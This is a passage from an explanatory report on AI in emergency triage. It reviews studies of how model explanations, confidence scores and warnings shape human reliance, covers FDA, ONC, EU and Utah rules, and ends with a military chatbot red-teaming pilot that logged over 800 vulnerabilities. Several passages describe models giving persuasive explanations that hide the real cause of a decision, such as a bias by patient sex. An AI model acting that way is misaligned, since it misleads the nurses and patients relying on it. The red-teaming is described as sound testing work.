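A larger experiment with unaltered model output found much less harm. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered first, read a model's analysis, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the eight models, 2.81% of answers changed from right to wrong.

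| Model | Model's own accuracy | Answers changed from wrong to right | Answers changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (an early post-training stage) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

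The differences between the larger models mean little, since GPT-5.1's 2.4% amounts to about two answers. The participants signed up on a recruitment website and reported their own medical training or clinical experience, so they were not necessarily doctors. The 45.7% score is another reason for doubt, because it is low for an exam that US doctors have to pass.

When the participant and the model both had the right answer, the participant still switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time. The emphasis of an analysis could also sway people. One participant had correctly relied on a patient's report of normal hearing, then changed the answer because the analysis mentioned that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues see this as loss aversion, because the text made one bad outcome stand out. A triage explanation that lists every frightening possibility could cause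 over-triage in the same way.

### Why don't people gain more from good advice?

In the same experiment, participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. When the model was right, participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one only 36.4% of the time. Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong. After reading the analyses, participants were still less accurate than the models, whose answers were right in 65.0% of the trials.

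Even the 36.4% may overstate how much people learned from correct advice. When both the participant and the model were wrong, 17.4% of participants still switched to the right answer. Some probably just reconsidered, or found a useful fact in an analysis that reached the wrong conclusion. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much of the overall gain came from the models.

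Doctors have had the same difficulty. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found, in a trial with 50 physicians, that access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

One suggested cause was that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore changed how doctors and the model worked together. They used the same cases and scoring method with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the system then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with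 conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's assessment, and 85% when they saw it first.

That result suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how the doctors used the model. The AI alone still had the highest average score, although its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant. The new design may not fully explain the improvement, because by 2026 doctors had also had more time to get used to such tools, and 42% of those who answered first already used generative AI at least weekly.

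Members of the public have the added problem of supplying the facts as well as judging the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who didn't use them. Participants left out details, and they didn't always take up the model's correct suggestions. An explanation can help only with the second problem. If Ellen Marsh tells a chatbot that she feels sick and tired but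 leaves out the pressure in her chest, she could make the wrong decision even if the chatbot's explanation is sound.

### Why do experiments on explanations disagree?

Two experiments seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) found that a model's explanations helped people both to use its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) concluded that one-sided explanations persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones.

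In the April experiment, 80 university students with science and engineering backgrounds answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 got six of the questions right and four wrong. In the May experiment, about 25 people in each of five groups judged a model's answers to eight science and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers recruited high school graduates who would understand the subject but probably couldn't solve the problems.

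| Test | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (April) | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Law school (April) | Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Law school (April) | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Law school (April) | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Engineering (May) | Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% |
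| Engineering (May) | Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Engineering (May) | Model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| Engineering (May) | Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Engineering (May) | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |

A high score in the last column is harder to get in the law school test, because participants had to reject the wrong answer and pick the right one from the other options. Participants in the engineering test only had to say that the answer was wrong.

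In April, the model's explanations raised people's accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% with its answer alone. Explanations were the only form of support that raised people's accuracy above the model's own 60%. But participants still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so the accuracy result is safer to rely on.

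The May results are not as bad for explanations as the paper's conclusion suggests. An explanation in favour of the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised acceptance of right answers much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. People who saw the full written reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the group with no explanation had the highest rate, at 47.3%.

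Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The rise from 54.2% to 58.0% could easily be due to chance, and so could the most hopeful result, the fall to 46.9% among people who saw arguments for and against.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The law school explanations still seem to have been more useful, probably in part because readers could check them. A logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each claim in the explanation with the text. Someone who can't do the physics has to judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds, whether or not it gives the model's real reasons.

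The explanations also differed in how many answer options they covered. For the law school test, the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options, so a reader who doubted the chosen answer could see what the model had written about the others. Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with picture puzzles, where the prompt asked a different model to explain only its preferred answer. People who saw that explanation corrected 16.2% of the model's errors, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are a poor way to explain a visual pattern. Explaining only one answer may also have made the explanations less useful, but the two possibilities can't be separated because the task, the model and the prompt all changed together.

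For Ellen Marsh, an explanation that covered the alternatives would give reasons for both level 3 and level 2. It could cite her stable vital signs for level 3, and for level 2 that the pressure across her chest may come from her heart and that nobody has recorded an electrocardiogram. A nurse could check each statement within seconds. "Level 3, because vital signs are stable" is also easy to check and true, but it gives the nurse no reason to look at the chest pressure again.

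People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In the law school test, participants gave probabilities a slightly higher trust rating than expert explanations (4.00 compared with 3.80 out of 5), but were less accurate with them (47.0% compared with 55.5%). In a further picture-puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the answer and stayed about the same after the explanation, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

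### Does it matter who reads the explanation?

Experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses.

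Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, and by 7.2 points compared with seeing the diagnosis alone. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, compared with 75%), so some of the gain came from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

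The reasoning doesn't seem to have made radiologists much better at spotting errors, either. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the wrong ones that came with little or none. They did worse with the list of five, following its first diagnosis between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. Naming alternatives is therefore not enough, and the explanation may need to include the evidence against the first choice.

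Lay people are easier to mislead than physicians. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

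If those two figures are percentage points, the explanations raise lay people's average accuracy only when the AI is right in more than about 62% of cases (21 divided by 34). Many current models would be right that often on common conditions. But even if average accuracy rises, someone with a melanoma that the AI calls harmless is less likely to see a doctor after reading the explanation. Explanations are most likely to mislead patients at home, who have nobody else to check the advice.

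### Do confidence scores and warnings help?

A confidence score could help a nurse decide which advice to check if the score is lower when the advice is wrong. On the law school test, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave wrong answers a very high probability, and people who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only its answers. Benning and colleagues found similar overconfidence in the German triage records described earlier.

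Scores looked more useful on the picture puzzles, where a different kind of AI spread its probabilities more widely. People who saw the scores corrected 37.5% of its errors, the highest share of any group, though again the difference was not significant. Cohen and colleagues then calculated the effect of a simple rule that used the AI's answer when its first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%.

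The gain came entirely from less under-reliance. The rule would have raised the share of right answers accepted from 75.8% to 95.0%, but lowered the share of errors corrected from 37.5% to 31.2%. In triage, that could be a bad trade if the uncorrected errors included missed emergencies. The researchers also applied the rule to existing answers rather than testing it on new people.

A second opinion from other models may be better than a model's opinion of itself. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a new trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It involved 72 doctors with AI training, who assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two additions:

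- a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark
- an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour, based on the average rating from three models of different families

Doctors with the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial didn't test the two additions separately, but the rating of each case probably accounted for most of the benefit. A general accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to decide which of six recommendations to reject.

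The 7.6 points are about half of the 14.0 points lost in the first trial, but this is only a rough guide to how much of the loss warnings recover. The two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT, and the second had no group that received error-free advice.

The planted errors may also have made the warnings look better than they would in a hospital. The researchers put these errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When models make errors on their own, they often make the same ones. In the triage conversations that Srirag and colleagues tested, models agreed with each other more than with the correct answer. If ChatGPT under-triaged Marsh because models in general underrate nausea and tiredness in women, the other three might well show a green light. A hospital should therefore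 test a warning system on mistakes its model has really made, and count how often the system wrongly flags good advice.

### Should people decide before they see the advice?

People who decide before seeing a model's recommendation have an independent judgement to compare with it. In the dermatology study, both lay people and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first, according to Columbia DBMI. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

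The trial by Everett and colleagues complicates this advice. The order made no significant difference overall, but doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One would expect this with an AI whose assessments scored close to 90%, because doctors who deferred to it usually gained. Deciding first offers protection when the AI is wrong, which was rare in this trial.

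People who decide first can also become attached to their own answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. Teams more often passed up a correct suggestion (3.9% of opportunities) than gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the chance to correct it 64.5% of the time.

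A model may agree with a wrong answer because it has seen that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent assessment contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI had answered first. If a nurse typed "indigestion, level 3" into Marsh's notes before asking for a second opinion, the model might repeat the diagnosis and the nurse might take that as confirmation.

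The system could avoid this problem by assessing the case without access to the nurse's answer, and showing its own only after the nurse has recorded one. Any disagreement would then prompt a closer look. The evidence supports this arrangement for models that make a fair number of errors. When a model is nearly always right, having the nurse decide first may do more harm than good, because the nurse may reject good advice.

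Most of this evidence comes from written cases rather than real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. Researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious error.

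### Do sources help?

Sources let readers check an answer against something other than the model's own argument. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) on general knowledge questions, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model's answer came with sources or its explanation was visibly inconsistent. Similarly, players in the trivia tournament abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question.

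People may find a source reassuring without checking it. Gor and colleagues found that players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question, though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. A link to a medical paper could similarly reassure a busy nurse who has no time to read it.

For triage, the most practical source is probably the patient's own record. A tool could quote the line about chest pressure next to its recommended level, and the nurse could confirm it with a glance or by asking Marsh. None of these experiments tested this in an emergency department, and a quotation can't show a symptom that is missing from the notes.

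## What have health services and regulators done?

Regulators have issued much guidance on AI in health care, but few binding rules that would catch a triage model's bias or missed emergencies. The main US test is whether a clinician can check the basis of a tool's advice. A separate US rule requiring software companies to disclose how their predictive tools perform ends on 28 December 2026. The EU AI Act classes emergency triage as a high-risk use, but the resulting duties won't apply before December 2027. Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI will issue prescriptions, only for acne, before any doctor has seen them.

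| Measure | Who must follow it | Position in early December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Nobody directly, but it interprets a law that binds software makers | Current version dates from January 2026 | Explanation and reliance |
| US transparency rule for predictive tools | Makers of certified health record software | Ends on 28 December | Explanation and bias |
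| US anti-discrimination rule for patient-care decision tools | Health providers that receive federal money | Duties began in May 2025 | Bias |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | Published in September 2025 | Bias and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers and users of triage systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Bias, explanation and reliance |
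| World Health Organization guidance on large models | Nobody (advice) | Published in January 2024 | Bias and reliance |
| Utah's draft law on clinical AI | Hospitals, developers and clinicians in Utah | Draft for the 2027 session | Reliance and liability |

### Can a clinician check the basis of the advice?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. Software that fails a condition may count as a device, and its maker may then need FDA's permission to sell it.

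Suppose a language model reads the notes on Ellen Marsh, the 58-year-old with pressure across her chest, and recommends a triage level. The conditions would apply as follows:

1. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. A model that reads typed notes passes, but one that reads the trace from Marsh's electrocardiogram fails.
2. It must work with medical information, such as her symptoms and recorded vital signs. The model passes.
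3. It must support or advise a health professional. A tool for the triage nurse passes, but a chatbot that advises Marsh at home fails.
4. The nurse must be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a triage tool to meet, because a nurse with little time may be unable to review anything. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA now treats time-critical use as a possible reason for software to fail this condition. FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". It will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. A suspected heart attack is among the most time-critical cases in triage, so a tool that recommends Marsh's level would probably count as a device.

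In its 2026 guidance, the FDA more openly accepts software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. This makes things easier for triage tools, which normally give one triage level.

The guidance has no separate test for language models. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) interprets it as applying the same questions to generative AI as to a simple set of rules. It is therefore unclear what counts as the "basis" of a language model's recommendation. The term could mean the patient details and medical knowledge that support the recommendation, which a model can list for the nurse to check. It could also mean whatever caused the model to give that answer, which nobody can reliably learn from its written reasoning.

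The FDA's advice to software makers fits the first meaning better. According to the National Law Review, its recommendations cover the software's intended use and patients, the information it needs, a plain-language account of how its maker developed and validated it, and relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is unknown. The last item could help Marsh, because a nurse using a tool that followed it would see that nobody had recorded an electrocardiogram. But a model that gave Marsh level 3 and an otherwise identical man level 2 could meet all of these recommendations. The nurse would confirm that Marsh's vital signs were stable and never learn that her sex had made the difference. The nurse could find out only if the maker's account gave validation results for women and men separately.

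The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so it excludes chatbots for patients. FDA's existing digital health policies still apply to patient software that counts as a device, and whether a chatbot counts depends largely on how its maker intends it to be used. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't address decision support for consumers. The law is therefore least clear for people who have no clinician to check the advice.

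### Why is the US dropping its disclosure rule?

Hospitals often get predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, as part of their health record software. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each such tool, a kind of summary known as a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also had to manage those risks.

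The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed both duties in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC had proposed to abolish 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but abolished 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version as significantly scaled back, but ONC kept the proposed removal of model cards.

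ONC gave two reasons for the proposed change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is partly convincing, because a nurse won't consult 31 items about a tool while a patient is waiting.

Model cards are more useful to the people who choose a hospital's software, though. A card that reported results by sex could warn them about a bias like DeepSeek's. Without that information, a hospital would have to run its own test on hundreds or thousands of pairs of cases. Large teaching hospitals can probably do this or demand the results in a contract, but small hospitals will find it harder.

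### Who has to look for bias?

The US rule that deals most directly with bias is a 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to cover a language model, a points table or a printed flowchart. From 1 May 2025, providers had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

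A triage model that reads ordinary notes almost always receives the patient's age and sex, so a hospital that uses one would have to act. The regulation doesn't define how much effort is reasonable and sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule in hiring. A hospital could delete the patient's sex from the notes and argue that it had dealt with the problem, though deletion has the drawbacks described earlier. A counterfactual test on the hospital's own notes would be better evidence of a reasonable effort.

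The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals assess tools for bias, monitor their quality after installation, report safety events confidentially and train staff. A hospital that buys a triage model could use these recommendations as a checklist, but they are voluntary and don't set a pass mark.

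The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large models is also advisory. It makes more than 40 recommendations for governments, companies and health providers, and warns that clinicians may overlook errors because of automation bias. One recommendation, which would go further than most existing law, is for independent audits after a model's release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

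England treats AI as one more source of clinical risk. Two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their software, have long required a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Triage software may also be a medical device under UK law. A safety officer could list "under-triages women with chest pain" as a hazard, but neither standard prescribes a test that would detect it.

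### What does the EU AI Act require for triage?

The EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, alongside systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The makers of these systems must examine their data for bias, state how accurate the systems are, and design them so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias.

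Awareness alone may not achieve much, since wrong advice lowered even the trained doctors' scores in the Pakistani trial. The Act doesn't require a hospital to show that its nurses reject wrong recommendations.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The hospital would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Marsh could learn that software had proposed level 3 and that the nurse had accepted it because Marsh's vital signs were stable. She might not learn whether the software would have proposed level 2 if she were a man.

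These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The stated purpose of the delay is to have technical standards ready before enforcement starts. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into either group, so its maker might get the later date.

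The Omnibus may also make bias easier to measure. A hospital that wants to compare triage levels across ethnic groups needs data on patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias.

It is less clear how the Act applies to general-purpose chatbots. A hospital that adapts a general model for triage may take on the maker's duties, because it has given the model a new, high-risk purpose. But OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT Health only gives health information, even though people ask it whether to go to hospital.

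### Utah's acne pilot

Utah lets companies test AI services that its licensing laws would otherwise block. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs temporary agreements that relax particular rules in return for safeguards and reporting. The first agreement on prescribing was with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for almost 200 drugs, including antidepressants and drugs that prevent blood clots (Aaron and Robertson, 2026, *The First AI Drug Prescriber*).

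Doctors on the state's licensing board objected in April 2026, when 11 of its 14 members signed a letter arguing that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day with a list of safeguards in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Unlike the board, the state describes renewals as routine, guideline-based work that often slows clinics down, on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

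The pilot that began in October 2026 goes further because the AI starts new treatment. Nolla Health's app offers adults in Utah creams and other topical acne treatments from $4.99 a month. It doesn't cover severe acne or prescribe pills. The doctor's role shrinks in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Doctor's review |
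|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | The rest, until 5 October 2027 | Reviews a weekly sample, after the AI has issued them |

Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that stage 2 ends with the 500th patient. ASCO AI in Oncology describes stage 2 as covering 500 patients, which would mean it ends with the 600th.

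Nolla's system may not be a language model. The company says it uses facial images and structured clinical data to select from preapproved treatments, and cannot improvise a prescription. An image classifier with fixed rules could do that, although a language model might still handle the conversation with the patient. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to relax human review than about how well language models prescribe.

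Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the rate in the pilot were 96%, doctors would disagree with about 16 of the 400 prescriptions in stage 2, but only after the AI had issued them. For acne creams, most of those disagreements are probably minor.

A high average can also hide poor results for a small group. Suppose clinicians agree with the AI for 98% of patients with lighter skin but only 78% of those with darker skin, who make up a tenth of all patients. Overall agreement would still be 96%. Stage 1 would include only about 10 patients with darker skin, and the doctor would disagree with the recommendations for about two of them, which could easily be put down to chance.

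A hundred patients are also too few to rule out rare, serious errors. If the AI made one such error for every 200 patients, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100 and an 8% chance of seeing none among the first 500. These samples would be even less adequate for triage. Only about 6% of the Boston emergency visits were level 1, so 100 patients would include about six who needed lifesaving treatment immediately.

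The state has other safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month contract with Nolla, bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm. Outside auditors approved by the state can check results using data that doesn't identify patients. The state also approves each pilot's performance benchmarks in advance and publishes them, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants how they would return to an earlier phase if results got worse.

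But Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The exemption for decision-support software probably doesn't cover the system, because it analyses images of the patient's face and, from stage 2, acts before a professional has reviewed its choice.

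### When does human review count?

On 24 November, the same Utah office published a draft law that defines what counts as a real review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out its main provisions. A licensed professional must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements would not count as meaningful review:

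- checking only a sample of outputs
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- verifying merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- letting the output take effect unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge each one

By this standard, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. Systems that act without such review could operate in Utah only under an agreement like Nolla's.

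The draft would also affect a triage tool that seems to leave the decision to the nurse. If the software placed Ellen Marsh in the level 3 queue unless the nurse objected, the nurse's silence would not count as a review. If a nurse had to confirm 40 triage levels in an hour while treating patients, her confirmations might not count either. This is stricter than requiring "a human in the loop", because it depends on whether the person has a realistic chance to disagree.

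A nurse who has a realistic chance to disagree may still use it badly, so a hospital would need to measure how often its nurses correct wrong triage levels and how often they override right ones. The draft doesn't set a standard for either, but it would make hospitals record in writing which version of each AI tool they use, which patients they use it for, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, whom to notify when the tool fails and who is legally responsible.

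Liability could also change how clinicians use a tool. Under the draft, the law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could rebut this by showing that a reasonable clinician would have noticed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

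Experiments with mock jurors suggest that ignoring an AI's warning can be legally risky. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 adults to consider a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A nurse worried about being sued might therefore accept a level 2 rating from an AI that she thought was wrong, especially if the hospital didn't know the tool's false-alarm rate.

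A second experiment suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's advice has a legal advantage. About 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The mock jurors judged written cases, while real jurors hear evidence and deliberate, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a courtroom.

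Utah's proposal has no bill number yet, and the state has asked for comments. Federal policy may move in a different direction. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

### Should rules demand explanations or good results?

Some rules, such as the FDA's fourth condition and the EU right to an explanation, depend on people being able to understand a decision. Others, such as Utah's benchmarks, depend on measured performance. The US rules for lenders and employers, described earlier, differ in the same way.

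In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that evidence of a system's accuracy matters more than an account of how it works, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Language models strengthen his case because they can give a convincing explanation that leaves out the real cause of a decision. They could easily satisfy a rule that required an explanation with every triage level, and the rule would not reveal a bias like DeepSeek's.

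The comparison with aspirin has limits. A tablet has the same ingredients from one year to the next, but a supplier can replace a language model within months, and the old results may not hold for the new version. Triage outcomes are also hard to define. Judging a model by its agreement with nurses treats their mistakes as correct, and hospital admission may depend partly on the triage level, since patients seen sooner may get more tests.

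Even when a system's average results are good, a patient who wants to challenge a particular decision needs a stated reason that someone can check, as with the carbon dioxide reading that ChatGPT Health discounted.

A busy hospital could run a trial that measures triage results. Nurses in the Californian study under-triaged 3.3% of visits. If a tool reduced this to 2.3%, a trial that randomly assigned patients to triage with or without it would need about 8,500 visits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A department with 40,000 visits a year would reach that number in about 11 weeks. Detecting a difference only among women with chest pain would take much longer, so hospitals might need to pool their data.

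Most published tests of language models in emergency triage, including the large German and Greek tests, have used past records, so the models' answers could not affect how long anyone waited. Several US emergency departments have used an AI called TriageGO with real patients, but it estimates risk with an older kind of machine learning, not a language model. Its results can show that nurses are able to work with a triage tool, but not how often a language model would miss an emergency.

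Evidence of a tool's results should count for more in triage than in lending. A refused borrower has time to read the reasons, correct a mistake and apply again, but an explanation that reaches Marsh after a heart attack comes too late to change her care. The nurse still needs reasons she can check during triage, and the hospital needs results for different groups of patients before it installs the tool. US model cards supplied some of those results, because they covered performance and validation as well as design. The federal government is removing the cards without requiring a trial of results in their place.

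## What has military medicine tried?

The US military has had clinicians search general chatbots for faults. They logged more than 800 possible weaknesses, including demographic bias, but the Defense Department released almost no details. The military has also funded models that prioritize casualties as a particular medic would. Medics strongly preferred a model with priorities like their own to one with different priorities, but this doesn't show that patients would get better care. Some of the priorities also conflict with the rule that armies must treat the wounded in order of medical need.

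### The red-teaming pilot

In January 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office announced the results of a red-teaming pilot, in which testers deliberately tried to make AI systems fail. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the pilot with the Defense Health Agency. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), they used fictional cases and logged over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

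Both tasks could affect triage, though neither was triage itself. If a summary of Ellen Marsh's notes left out the pressure across her chest, a nurse who read only the summary would have little reason to suspect a heart problem.

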